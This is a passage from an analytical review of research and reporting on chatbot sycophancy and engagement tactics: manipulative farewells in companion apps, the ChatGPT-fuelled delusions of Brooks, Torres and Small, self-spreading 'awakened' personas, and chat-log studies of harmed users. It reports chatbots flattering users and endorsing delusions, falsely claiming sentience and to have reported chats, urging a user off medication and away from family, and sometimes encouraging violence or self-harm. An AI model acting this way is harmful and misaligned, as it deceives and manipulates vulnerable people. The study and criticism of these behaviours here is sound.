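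The comparison with a control group is strong evidence that the reward models caused the increases. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the replies the reward models selected were more flattering, or whether users were better off. People may have kept talking because the stories were better. GPT-J is also very weak by today's standards, and the experiment is best read as evidence of what one company was optimising for in 2023.

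Companies now tend to describe their products as entertainment. Karandeep Anand, who became Character.AI's chief executive in 2025, told CNN (2025) that he wanted people to create stories with the app instead of passively consuming social media. Futurism reports that he also rejected the word "companion" and called Character.AI primarily a role-play app. AI Engineer's profile of the company, *Conversational AI and interactive entertainment*, describes its Kaiju models as designed for engaging conversation and efficient serving. In their app-store listings, Replika called itself "The AI companion who cares" and Chai called itself a "Social AI platform". None of these descriptions identifies the reward signal used in training, and an entertainment company has as much reason to want people to stay as a companion company does.

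### When the user says goodbye

Goodbyes are useful to study because the user has just said they want to stop talking. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in between 11.5 and 23.2 per cent of conversations across three sets of chatbot data, rising to more than half among the most engaged users.

The researchers had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. It exchanged four messages with a chatbot and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". The researchers collected 200 responses from each app and judged whether each was emotionally manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.AI and 13.5 on Chai, an average of 37.4 per cent across the five. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced no manipulative responses.

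They next tested five of the six tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults each talked for 15 minutes to Jessie, a companion built on GPT-4, and then said goodbye. Jessie was randomly assigned to answer with either a neutral farewell or one of the manipulative replies, and participants could leave or chat for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of these exchanges on a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

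| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies on the apps | Average time stayed | Wish to quit the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Guilt over neglect | "I exist solely for you" | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to answer | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 60 |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 43 |
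| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the farewell | Carrying on as before | 3.2% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 46 |

(The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some replies used several tactics. For the ratings, the neutral reply was a plainer "Okay. That's all for now".)

All five tactics kept people chatting longer than the neutral farewell did. The most effective was the promise of one more thing. Participants who received it sent an average of 3.6 further messages, against 0.23 in the neutral group. De Freitas and colleagues describe this as an increase of up to 14 times, but the baseline was close to zero and the extra time was less than a minute and a half. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, the same tactic worked as well after a 5-minute chat as after a 15-minute one.

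Questionnaire answers suggested that curiosity kept participants reading after the hook. The other tactics made some people angry. Anger was associated with more messages but not with longer stays, perhaps because angry participants stayed only long enough to object. One asked, "Are you threatening me?" Many others were polite, and some reassured Jessie or offered to come back later. Enjoyment did not explain the longer stays under any tactic.

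Replies that used restraint or guilt over neglect sharply increased people's wish to quit the app and to warn others about it. The hook did neither, though people still rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell. A company that tracked only complaints would have little reason to remove the hook, which was the most effective tactic. However, the participants were paid, had not known Jessie beforehand, and were told by the researchers when to say goodbye. The experiments cannot show whether such replies increase use over months or eventually drive people away.

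### Design, training or role-play

De Freitas and colleagues leave open why the apps produced these replies. A developer could have written a system prompt telling characters to object when a user leaves. That would be a deliberate design choice, and the prompt or an internal document could prove it.

Training could also teach chatbots to delay goodbyes without anyone intending it. Under Chai's 2023 labels, a friendly "good night" would usually count as unengaging because it would be among the last replies in the conversation, while "before you go" would count as engaging if the user stayed long enough. A reward model trained on enough farewells might then score delaying replies higher. Yet Chai had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such tactics, so its published method does not seem to have made its chatbots unusually likely to use them, at least by the time of the audit.

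Some of the replies may have been in character. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a chatbot playing a jealous lover would be expected to protest when a user says goodbye. The restraint message in the experiment, taken from a real app, opened with a stage direction of the character grabbing the user's arm. To separate role-play from a trained tendency, researchers could test the same character on several models and several characters on the same model. Flourish shows that an app can let users leave without protest, but it differs from the other apps in too many ways for the comparison to reveal the cause.

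Role-play does not determine whether a reply is manipulative. Someone who asked for a jealous character may enjoy its protest when they try to leave, but they may also need to go to bed. On Klenk's account, the protest is manipulative if the company keeps it because it prolongs conversations rather than because it gives users a reason to stay.

### Affection, sentience and "only I understand you"

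A chatbot that declares affection could keep users talking longer by making it feel unkind to leave. Claiming to be sentient adds to this, since a goodbye can only hurt something that has feelings. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) treats companions as objects of both attachment and care, so a user may turn to a chatbot for comfort and also feel responsible for it. Telling a user "only I understand you" works differently, by making other people seem less worth talking to. If the user then sees less of their friends, they have more time to spend with the chatbot.

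There is little direct evidence for these effects. Telling participants "I exist solely for you" and then pleading with them to stay added only 26 seconds, the smallest gain of any tactic, and guilt did not explain any of the results. But the participants had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, and guilt usually depends on a closer relationship. Some users of commercial apps do form one. When Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users described something like grief. Affection is also associated with longer conversations in the chat logs of people who reported harm, though either could have led to the other.

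### Loneliness and adult choice

A long conversation may also be a sign that the app is helping. Julian De Freitas, who led the farewell study, also led *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024). In one experiment, talking to a companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking to another person, while watching YouTube did not reduce it. In another, people who talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day became less lonely over a week. The main reason seemed to be that they felt heard. Participants also underestimated how much the conversations would help.

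The human partner in that comparison was a stranger. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* describes the relief as temporary and cites another study, in which daily texting with a randomly assigned person reduced loneliness more than texting with an AI companion. This second comparison slightly favoured the human, because the pairs had met briefly in person beforehand. Results from 15 minutes a day also don't show the effect of two hours a day, the average on Character.AI. Longer use could help more, help less or crowd out other company.

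*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) is mainly about risks, but it also lists several possible benefits. Companions might help people work through problems in their relationships, and might be especially useful to people whose disabilities make it hard to take part in social life. A well-designed companion could also increase a person's autonomy.

Adults can also claim a right to such company whether or not it is good for them. They spend evenings on novels and video games without having to prove a benefit, and someone who knows a character is software may reasonably prefer it to television. This is a good argument against banning companion apps for adults or treating every long session as a symptom. It is a weak defense of the farewell tactics, because a person who says goodbye has also made a choice. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which participants kept writing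 after a manipulative reply. In three quarters of them, the participant said again that they wanted to leave.

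## Adults told they were chosen or had made great discoveries

Many of the adults who came to believe they had made a great discovery or had a cosmic mission were using ChatGPT for office work, writing or quick explanations, not looking for a companion. Allan Brooks, Eugene Torres and Micky Small have each told reporters how this happened to them in spring 2025, around the time of the faulty GPT-4o update.

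### Allan Brooks and a new mathematics

Brooks, a Canadian who had dissolved his recruiting business during his divorce, thought of ChatGPT as an enhanced search engine. On 6 May 2025, after his eight-year-old son had shown him a video about the digits of pi, he asked ChatGPT to explain the number, according to *Man vs. Machine*, a profile in the magazine Toronto Life (Milton, 2026). He then remarked that mathematics seemed to take a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, and ChatGPT praised the remark as deeply insightful. It might have ended the matter by mentioning that physicists have described space and time with four-dimensional mathematics for more than a century.

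The New York Times examined the 21 days of conversation that followed. Brooks and ChatGPT developed a theory in which numbers interact with time and named it "chronoarithmics". On the fifth day, Brooks named ChatGPT Lawrence, because his friends had long joked that he would get rich and have a British butler by that name. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens*, a syndicated copy of the Times report, recounts that the chatbot told him the theory could have valuable uses.

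ChatGPT then claimed that the new mathematics could break the encryption that protects online systems, and Brooks came to believe that the world's technological infrastructure was in imminent danger. According to CBS News, ChatGPT encouraged him to warn government agencies and later told him that those agencies were watching him.

Brooks had doubts throughout. He asked ChatGPT for an honest opinion more than 50 times, according to Futurism, and once asked whether he sounded crazy or delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," it replied. He asked this in the same conversation where ChatGPT had already called his ideas groundbreaking many times, and each reassurance made the next one more likely. Mathematical work suggests that flattery can mislead even a user who suspects it.

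Fortune (2025) reports that he broke free after about three weeks, 300 hours and more than a million words of conversation, with help from Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini had not taken part in the earlier conversation, which may have mattered more than any difference between it and ChatGPT. When the Times reporters had Gemini and Anthropic's Claude continue the conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had.

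When Brooks confronted ChatGPT, it said that none of it was real. The theory was a mixture of genuine mathematics and nonsense. Brooks told the American broadcaster NPR, in a report carried by Michigan Public (2026), that he had suicidal thoughts and felt deeply ashamed. He had no history of mental illness and is now in therapy. According to Nolan (2025) in Fortune China, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the full transcript and found that ChatGPT had repeatedly and falsely told Brooks it had flagged their conversations to OpenAI. Brooks is suing OpenAI, claiming that its product drove him into delusion and destroyed his reputation.

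### Eugene Torres and the false universe

Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he asked it about simulation theory, the idea that we live in a digital copy of the world, run by a powerful computer. The forum post *AI: The psychodramas and the traumas* quotes the Times's report that ChatGPT told him his description "hits at the core of many people's private, unshakable intuitions". ChatGPT treated his interest as a sign that he had noticed something wrong with reality, when it could have explained the arguments philosophers make for and against the hypothesis.

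The chatbot soon told Torres that he was one of the "Breakers", which it described as "souls seeded into false systems to wake them from within". Ha (2025) says in *Spiraling with ChatGPT*, a TechCrunch summary of the Times report, that it also encouraged him to stop taking his sleeping pills and anti-anxiety medication, take more ketamine, and cut off his family and friends. He did all of this. Cutting off his family and friends removed the people most likely to talk him out of the belief. The changes in medication and drug use could also have affected his sleep, mood and perception, so it's hard to say how much of his state came directly from the chatbot's claims about the universe.

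The Times report opened by saying that ChatGPT had distorted Torres's sense of reality and, by his account, almost killed him. The technology blogger John Gruber objected the same day that the report showed ChatGPT had fed Torres's paranoia and delusions, but offered "zero evidence" that it had caused them (Gruber, 2025). Gruber is right that the transcript cannot settle the cause. But Torres and his mother told the Times that he had no history of mental illness that might cause a break with reality. And advice to give up medication and friends is dangerous whether or not the chatbot started the delusion.

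Torres eventually became suspicious and challenged ChatGPT, which said it had lied to him and manipulated him. It then claimed to have reformed morally and urged him to expose what it had done. When the Times published its report in June, Torres believed that he was talking to a sentient AI and that he had to stop OpenAI from removing its morality.

The confession is weak evidence that ChatGPT had ever planned to deceive him, because a dramatic admission of guilt is a natural reply to an accusation of manipulation, especially in a conversation already full of conspiracies.

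### Micky Small and the promised soulmate

Small, a screenwriter in southern California, had worked on scripts with ChatGPT almost daily for about a year and a half. In April 2025 she asked it how long they had been writing stories together. It gave the correct figure, then said it felt as if they had been "building worlds" for "much longer". Small, who has long believed in past lives, wanted to know more.

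She maintains that she never asked for role-play or for stories about her own past lives. In the NPR report *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* (Bond, 2026), she recalls the chatbot telling her that it had been with her "through lifetimes" as her scribe. By her account, ChatGPT introduced the idea, and her existing beliefs made it attractive.

The chatbot named itself Solara. It told Small that she was many thousands of years old (CBS News and NPR quote different figures) and had been a cabaret singer in France and a priestess in Egypt. It said she would win an Emmy, find a creative partner to help her break into Hollywood, and be reunited with her soulmate, a writer called Aven. Small already wanted these things. She was soon talking to Solara for more than ten hours a day.

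At first she had thought the claims were "absolutely insane", and she kept asking whether they were true. When she questioned whether Aven existed, ChatGPT replied that Aven had a body and brushed her teeth in the morning like anyone else. Such details can make a story more convincing, but a language model can produce them just as easily for an invented person.

ChatGPT then told Small that Aven would be waiting on a bench at a nature reserve near Santa Barbara just before sunset on 27 April. When Small visited in advance and found no bench, ChatGPT moved the meeting to a beach a mile away. On the evening of the meeting, she waited in the cold while ChatGPT assured her that Aven was coming.

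Nobody came. Back in her car, she asked ChatGPT what had happened. In its ordinary voice, it said the promise had not been true and apologized. It then returned to the Solara character, told her that her soulmate was not ready, and praised her courage. ChatGPT could give the correct answer, but weeks of conversation in Solara's voice had probably made returning to the character the more natural continuation.

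The second meeting was to be at a Los Angeles bookshop on 24 May at 3:14 p.m. Small went, and again nobody came. When she confronted ChatGPT, it wrote, "I didn't just break your heart once. I led you there twice." This time she stopped believing it. She reread the transcripts to work out what had happened and discussed it with her therapist. She still uses chatbots, but when she feels herself being drawn in, she tells them to return to what she calls "assistant mode".

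### "Awakened" chatbots and spiralism

Solara told Small that she was living in "spiral time", in which past, present and future happen at once. Other ChatGPT users met similar language that spring. Futurism's *People Are Becoming Obsessed with ChatGPT and Spiraling Into Severe Delusions* (2025) collected accounts from relatives and friends, some of whom supplied screenshots. One man had begun calling the chatbot "Mama" and describing himself as the messiah of a new AI religion. ChatGPT told a woman going through a painful break-up that she had been chosen to bring a "sacred system version" of it online, and called another man "The Flamekeeper". A third man asked for help with a screenplay and within weeks believed that he and the AI had to save the planet from climate disaster by bringing about a "New Enlightenment".

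In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025), a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, describes searching hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts for such cases. Typically, a user announced that they had "awakened" their chatbot and then began posting its writings. The chatbot's persona had a name and claimed some form of self-awareness. It often wrote about spirals, recursion and a "Flame" of consciousness, and might call its user a "Flamebearer". Lopez calls the loose, quasi-religious set of ideas in these texts "spiralism". The chatbots seem to have largely invented these ideas.

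Users helped the personas spread by sharing "seeds", short texts meant to bring out a similar persona in somebody else's chatbot, and "spores", which record enough about one persona to recreate it in a new conversation or on another company's model. Lopez tried a few seeds, and about half produced the right sort of persona, even in the newer GPT-5. Many users also took on larger projects with their persona, such as founding an online community, writing a manifesto or campaigning for AI rights. Lopez calls these projects a very consistent development, but CivAI's *Parasitic AI* estimates that they occur in about 30 per cent of cases.

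The similar vocabulary could have come from ChatGPT's training, which was the same for everyone using the same version. Users also read each other's posts and pasted each other's seeds, which could have spread the vocabulary. Lopez thinks GPT-4o was almost the only model that produced such personas without being asked. Small's account fits this view, because she says she did not ask for role-play, but it is only one case.

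Lopez found almost nothing of this kind before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April. The sycophantic update of late April came too late to explain the rise, and so did the expanded memory feature announced on 10 April, unless OpenAI had been testing it widely beforehand. Lopez therefore suspects an update of 27 March. That date is close to the release of GG, the version OpenAI restored in its rollback. If Lopez is right, GG was already encouraging such personas. But the dates come from Reddit posts, and people may post more about a subject after seeing others do so.

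The word "parasitic" is contentious. Lopez applies it to personas that get users to spread them and also harm those users, mainly by reinforcing false beliefs. Lopez writes that psychosis was the exception and that many cases seemed fairly benign. One reader replied that people who think their chatbot is sentient may simply be trying to help it out of misguided altruism. Lopez answered that many also seemed driven by an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot had encouraged. *Persona Parasitology*, a later post, examines what the comparison with parasites predicts. At a minimum, a text that gets people to repost it will spread further than one that does not, even if nothing in the chatbot wants it to spread.

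Nobody knows how many people have had such experiences. In the comments under the post, Lopez reported 115 recorded cases on Reddit and guessed that the total was between about 2,000 and the tens of thousands. The Human Line Project, a support organisation founded in April 2025, has heard from more than 400 people, some of whom contacted it about a friend or relative. People who post enthusiastically about an awakened chatbot differ from people who seek help after a crisis, and neither group is a random sample of users, since both leave out people who ignored the chatbot's flattery. The chat logs of people who reported harm give a better idea of how often chatbots make claims of special status, but only within that group.

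### The Alabama lawsuit

Christian Faith Madison, of Alabama, died in June 2025 at age 29. Her family filed a wrongful-death suit against OpenAI in California in June 2026. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Dupré, 2026) reports the family's allegation that ChatGPT fed her grandiose religious delusions and encouraged her suicide. The title quotes words that the suit attributes to ChatGPT. According to the suit, Madison began using the chatbot in December 2024 for emails and expenses, and the relationship deepened as they talked more.

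The family also alleges that the chatbot formed an emotional bond with her and convinced her that her death was part of a divine mission, according to El Imparcial's *Una familia demandó a OpenAI por homicidio culposo* (2026), a Mexican newspaper report. In the suit, the family alleges that GPT-4o is a defective product and seeks compensation, punitive damages and court orders requiring further safeguards. OpenAI did not reply to Dupré's request for comment.

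### How the conversations escalated

The conversations of Brooks, Torres and Small escalated in broadly similar ways. ChatGPT read something remarkable into an ordinary message and offered the user a secret or a mission. It later explained away disagreement or disappointment, and it urged the user to act soon.

Brooks's case comes closest to this pattern. His remark about four dimensions was treated as a discovery, and then as an emergency he had to report. The claim that government agencies were watching him offered an explanation if they didn't respond, so even their silence could seem to confirm the danger.

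Torres's first question was already about a hidden reality, so ChatGPT had less to add. His belief also gave him a way to explain disagreement, since people who doubted him could be those who had not yet woken up. ChatGPT told Brooks to warn the authorities, whereas the urgent action for Torres was to change his own medication and relationships.

In Small's case, ChatGPT brought up the extraordinary idea after a simple factual question. It had to explain away the missing bench and then the missing soulmate, more than other people's doubts. The action it urged, a meeting at a set place and time, was hopeful.

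Chad Nicholls, a 50-year-old from Ohio with a background in coding, told CBS News that he had asked ChatGPT for parenting advice and ended up discussing his childhood trauma. ChatGPT told him that he was teaching it empathy and had discovered a new way to train AI. He spent the next six months and a lot of money trying to build a free therapy chatbot, and withdrew from his family. The software failed whenever he tested it. When he asked whether the project was real, ChatGPT replied, "Oh yeah, absolutely."

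How easily users could check their beliefs seems to have affected how the delusions ended. Small could see that nobody had come to the bookshop, although it took two failed meetings to convince her. Brooks could not judge the mathematics and needed a second opinion. Nicholls recognised his own situation in a television report about Brooks. A man named James, who believed he had to rescue his chatbot, recognised his when he read about Brooks in the Times. Torres had no comparable way to test whether the universe was false, and ChatGPT's explanation led him into another delusion.

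## The chat logs of 19 people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who said that using chatbots had harmed them psychologically. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Reporters who describe a delusional spiral tend to quote its most striking messages, so readers cannot tell how typical those messages were. The researchers had the whole logs and could count how often such messages appeared.

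### Who took part

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey in which people could describe their experience and upload their chat logs. They advertised it on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. Other logs came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. Allan Brooks helped put the team in touch with participants.

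The researchers left out logs that were in other languages, hard to process or free of any sign of delusion, which is why all 19 logs contain delusions. Like other collections of transcripts from people who report harm, the study cannot show how common such spirals are. It also has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these chatbots flattered their users more than chatbots usually do.

Nine of the logs involved pseudoscientific theories, such as a way to travel faster than light, and nine involved a supposedly sentient AI. After the chatbot explained some physics incorrectly, one person came to believe they could see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay with the chatbot. A third challenged the chatbot's claims with articles and other people's accounts. The chatbot dismissed this evidence and persuaded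 the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others wanted to suppress. Six people developed rituals. One of them used a special greeting to confirm that the same persona was still there. One participant died by suicide while exchanging messages with the chatbot.

One person supplied 121,415 messages, or 31 per cent of the total, while five people supplied a single conversation each. Of the messages whose model the researchers could identify, 81 per cent came from chats with GPT-4o and 11.8 per cent from chats with GPT-5. GPT-5 also flattered users and endorsed delusions, but the researchers had too little data to compare the two models. The logs provide no evidence about teenagers. The researchers report ages for only four participants, all between 30 and 55, although their table of participants lists age bands for five.

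### Labelling the messages

The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up a list of 53 behaviours, which they call codes, later cut to 28. Some codes, such as claiming to be sentient, apply to the chatbot's messages, and others, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, apply to the user's.

There were too many messages to label by hand, so the researchers had Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, read each message along with the three before it and score how well each code fitted the message from 0 to 10. A score of 7 or more counted as a match for most codes, but the cutoff was 9 for codes about harm and a few others.

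To check the labels, the researchers drew 20 messages for each code, 560 in all. Three of them judged each message without seeing Gemini's answer. Gemini agreed with the majority 77.9 per cent of the time, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Given how often each side said yes, random labelling would have produced agreement on about 48.9 per cent of the messages. A measure called Cohen's kappa allows for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

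(0.779 − 0.489) / (1 − 0.489) ≈ 0.57

The kappa was 0.566, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human raters agreed with each other only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.613 on a version of the measure for several raters.

Gemini applied a code 116 times when the human majority did not, and missed only 8 cases that the majority coded. Its error rate varied widely between codes. The table below gives the main results. Each share is the average of the 19 participants' individual shares, so the longest logs don't dominate.

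| Behaviour | Average share of messages | Gemini's labels confirmed by the human majority |
|---|---|---|
| **Chatbot** | | |
| Praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Raises metaphysical themes, such as awakening | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Misrepresents its own abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
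| Endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
| **User** | | |
| Shows delusional thinking | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |

The figure for sentience claims is among the most reliable, because the human raters' labels nearly always matched Gemini's. The code covers statements such as "I love you" as well as outright claims to be conscious.

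The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. This code comes closest to measuring claims of special status, although it also covers claims that the ideas in the chat are important. The human majority rejected nine of Gemini's thirteen labels, and the raters barely agreed with each other (kappa of 0.167). If only four in thirteen labels were right across all the logs, the true rate would be about 12 per cent instead of 37.5, which is still more than one reply in ten. Thirteen messages are far too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to show that the published figure may be several times too high.

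### Whether a summary is sycophantic

Moore and colleagues report that more than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. (The figure in the introduction to an earlier preprint is more than 80 per cent.) The researchers counted a message as sycophantic if it matched any of several codes, including praise, grand significance and "reflective summary".

In a reflective summary, the chatbot restates the user's message to show that it has understood. The definition includes neutral summaries and excludes any that add new content. A chatbot can give an accurate summary without agreeing with the user or praising anyone. Counsellors use the same technique, and a chatbot that first checks what a user means is better able to disagree. Most reflective summaries should not count as sycophancy if it is defined as validation beyond what the facts warrant.

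The researchers included restatements because they often saw a chatbot rephrase a user's idea, extend it, and then tell the user that the idea was unique and had grand implications. Restating a delusion without comment can also sound like acceptance, and it adds another copy of the delusion to the conversation history. But in the pattern they describe, the flattery comes from the extension and the praise, which other codes already cover.

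Dropping the summaries would hardly change the total, because praise alone appears in 65 per cent of messages. The praise code has a similar weakness, since it covers any "great idea" and any reassurance, whether or not the user deserved it. The 70 per cent figure is therefore better read as the share of messages with a validating tone. The 29.4 per cent of messages that endorsed a delusion are a closer measure of sycophancy, because in them the chatbot affirmed something false or wildly implausible.

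### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Gemini marked 81 user messages as suicidal and 133 as violent towards others. Because these codes were sensitive, two researchers read all of the marked messages and kept 69 of the suicidal ones and 82 of the violent ones. They then looked at how the chatbot had responded. The response categories overlap, since a reply can acknowledge a feeling and also discourage the act.

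| Chatbot's response | After suicidal messages | After violent messages |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or assisted harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

Acknowledging the feelings is not a failure, since the researchers cite clinical work suggesting that talking carefully about suicidal or violent thoughts can help. The last row is more troubling. One user who believed that an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend wrote that he would find a way to kill the people responsible. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and, if he still wanted to "burn them" after that, do it with her beside him.

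One passage in the preprint says chatbots encouraged violence in 17 per cent of cases, but its other passages and the later summary give 33.3 per cent. The lower figure may have been confused with the share of cases in which chatbots discouraged violence, which was 16.7 per cent.

These percentages are less certain than the care taken over the users' messages might suggest, because Gemini labeled the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, a majority of the human reviewers confirmed only three of Gemini's ten labels for encouraging violence, and the same number for encouraging self-harm. The messages also came from few people, with only two participants writing more than four violent messages and only three writing more than four suicidal ones. The study shows that chatbots sometimes encouraged violence or self-harm when people were in a crisis, but its rates describe a handful of conversations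 and should not be applied to chatbots in general.

Many participants went through repeated crises while using the chatbot. Moore and colleagues take this as a sign that giving out a helpline number may not be enough for everyone, and suggest that trained crisis responders could review flagged chats and join them.

### Romance and the length of conversations

The preprint reports both that 15 of the 19 participants expressed romantic interest in the chatbot and that all 19 did. Fifteen is the number who wrote at least five messages with that label, which seems to explain the difference.

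To see whether such talk went with longer use, Moore and colleagues fitted a regression for each code. For every message, it predicts how many more messages the conversation will contain:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (1 if the code is present, 0 if not) + b₂ × (fraction of the conversation completed) + error

Because the equation uses logarithms, e raised to the power b₁ gives a ratio. If b₁ is 0.7, for example, about twice as many messages follow a message with the code as follow one without it at the same relative point. The ratio was more than 2 for romantic messages from either side and more than 1.5 for the chatbot's claims of sentience. Ascribing grand significance also went with longer conversations.

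The regression mainly shows that romantic messages appeared in long conversations. It provides little evidence that declarations of love kept people talking, because it compares how many messages remained at the same fraction of the way through each conversation. Halfway through, a conversation of 600 messages has 300 left, and one of 14 messages has 7, so the comparison largely reflects the total length of the conversations.

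Suppose a woman asks a chatbot short work questions at lunch and spends her evenings in a romantic role-play. Her romantic messages will predict long conversations even if nothing the chatbot wrote kept her up later than she had planned. Long conversations could also lead to romantic messages, because a romantic reply is a more natural continuation after several hours of intimate talk. Loneliness could cause both the romance and the long evenings. The regression doesn't adjust for such differences between people or topics. The researchers did allow for similarity between messages from the same person, but this only makes the margins of error more realistic.

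The paper's abstract says that these topics "could promote or result from user over-engagement", which is fair. Its conclusion says that relational themes "promoted extremely long conversations", but these data cannot show that the themes made the conversations longer. The experiment with the companion Jessie could show that certain farewells delayed people's departure, because its researchers assigned the farewells at random.

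A second analysis covered the next three messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot would do the same were 7.4 times the baseline, and the odds of a sentience claim were 3.9 times. This is consistent with a chatbot that returns users' affection. But the baseline came from all the logs, including long stretches about work and physics, so part of the increase arises because romantic messages cluster in romantic conversations.

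The researchers recommend that general-purpose chatbots should not express romantic or platonic attachment to users or misrepresent themselves as sentient. They acknowledge that this could get in the way of harmless fiction, but note that one participant began by writing fiction and ended up believing that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character. This case shows that fiction is not always a safe setting, but one case is not enough to estimate how many writers a ban would protect or inconvenience.

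### Who influenced whom

According to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), a university article about the study, a spiral starts when a person presents an unusual or grandiose idea and the chatbot affirms it. A sceptic could still doubt that the chatbot made any difference. People have long built radio and television into their delusions, and these users might have become just as deluded with a chatbot that never agreed with them.

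In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the order of the messages in the 19 logs to model how delusional messages influence later ones. They labelled 28.6 per cent of the chatbots' messages and 15.3 per cent of the users' messages as endorsing a delusion. In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, an effect that fades with every turn. Users and chatbots can influence each other's later messages and their own.

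| Direction of influence | Initial strength | Turns until half has faded | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

(Strengths and contributions are in log-odds. An increase of 0.69 doubles the odds that a message is delusional, and an increase of 1.09 roughly triples them.)

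A delusional message from the user strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's own earlier messages had by far the largest average effect on its later ones, as one would expect from a program that continues a text containing its own past claims.

Mehta and colleagues then removed the path from chatbot to user, so that in the model the chatbot could respond to the user but not influence them. This version fitted the logs far worse, with a test statistic of 2,988, when anything above about 8 would have been statistically significant. The chatbot's messages therefore helped predict what the user would write next, even after allowing for the user's own earlier messages.

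This counts against the purely one-way account, but prediction doesn't prove causation, because something outside the model could drive both sides. If a user who has not slept for two days opens a conversation about a sacred mission, both the user and the chatbot are likely to write delusional messages for hours, whether or not the chatbot strengthens the belief. The labels also record what people wrote, which may differ from how firmly they believed it. Jared Moore, who led the chat-log study, was also cautious about causation, telling Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Huge Study of Chats Between Delusional Users and AI Finds Alarming Patterns* that chatbots "seem to encourage, or at least play a role in" the spirals.

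The result is useful for safety testing even if the question of cause remains unresolved. Many safety tests check how a chatbot answers a simulated user who expresses a delusion. Mehta and colleagues argue that tests should also check whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing one. *DelusionEval* (2026), a later test of newer models, starts from real conversation histories of this kind.

### What users remembered

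Chat logs do not record what a person was hoping for or what was happening at home. For *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals* (2026), Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. The researchers recruited them from an online community for people with this experience. The interviews began in November 2025 and lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. Many of the people in the chat-log study also gave interviews for this project, so the two studies are not independent.

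The interviewees had often started with practical tasks, as Brooks, Torres and Small had. Over time they turned to the chatbot for emotional support, role-play or intensive work on a shared project, typically a technical invention or a sweeping theory. Some came to treat it as an intellectual authority, and several believed it was alive. Some acted on their beliefs by publicising their work, contacting outsiders or pursuing patents. They described lost sleep and money and strained relationships, and some had rejected the concerns of relatives and others around them.

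Their accounts suggest that claims of special status appealed to them partly because the flattery offered something they already wanted, much as Solara had promised Small an Emmy and a soulmate. In *Understanding Lived Experiences During Maladaptive Human-Chatbot Interactions*, a conference poster about the same interviews, one participant recalls the chatbot "planting seeds of grandiosity, uniqueness, and how I'm special". Another says it played on a wish for discovery, visibility and validation. Others mention a midlife crisis, or a shortcut to being remembered.

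People may reinterpret a painful episode when they look back on it, and members of a support community learn from each other how to describe what happened. An interviewee who now says the chatbot planted an idea may be right, but only the log could confirm it.

Some participants kept using chatbots afterwards. One had tried to get the chatbot to help analyse the spiral, and another said they would not stop because "I'm too productive with them".

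## A mathematical model of a flattering chatbot and a rational user

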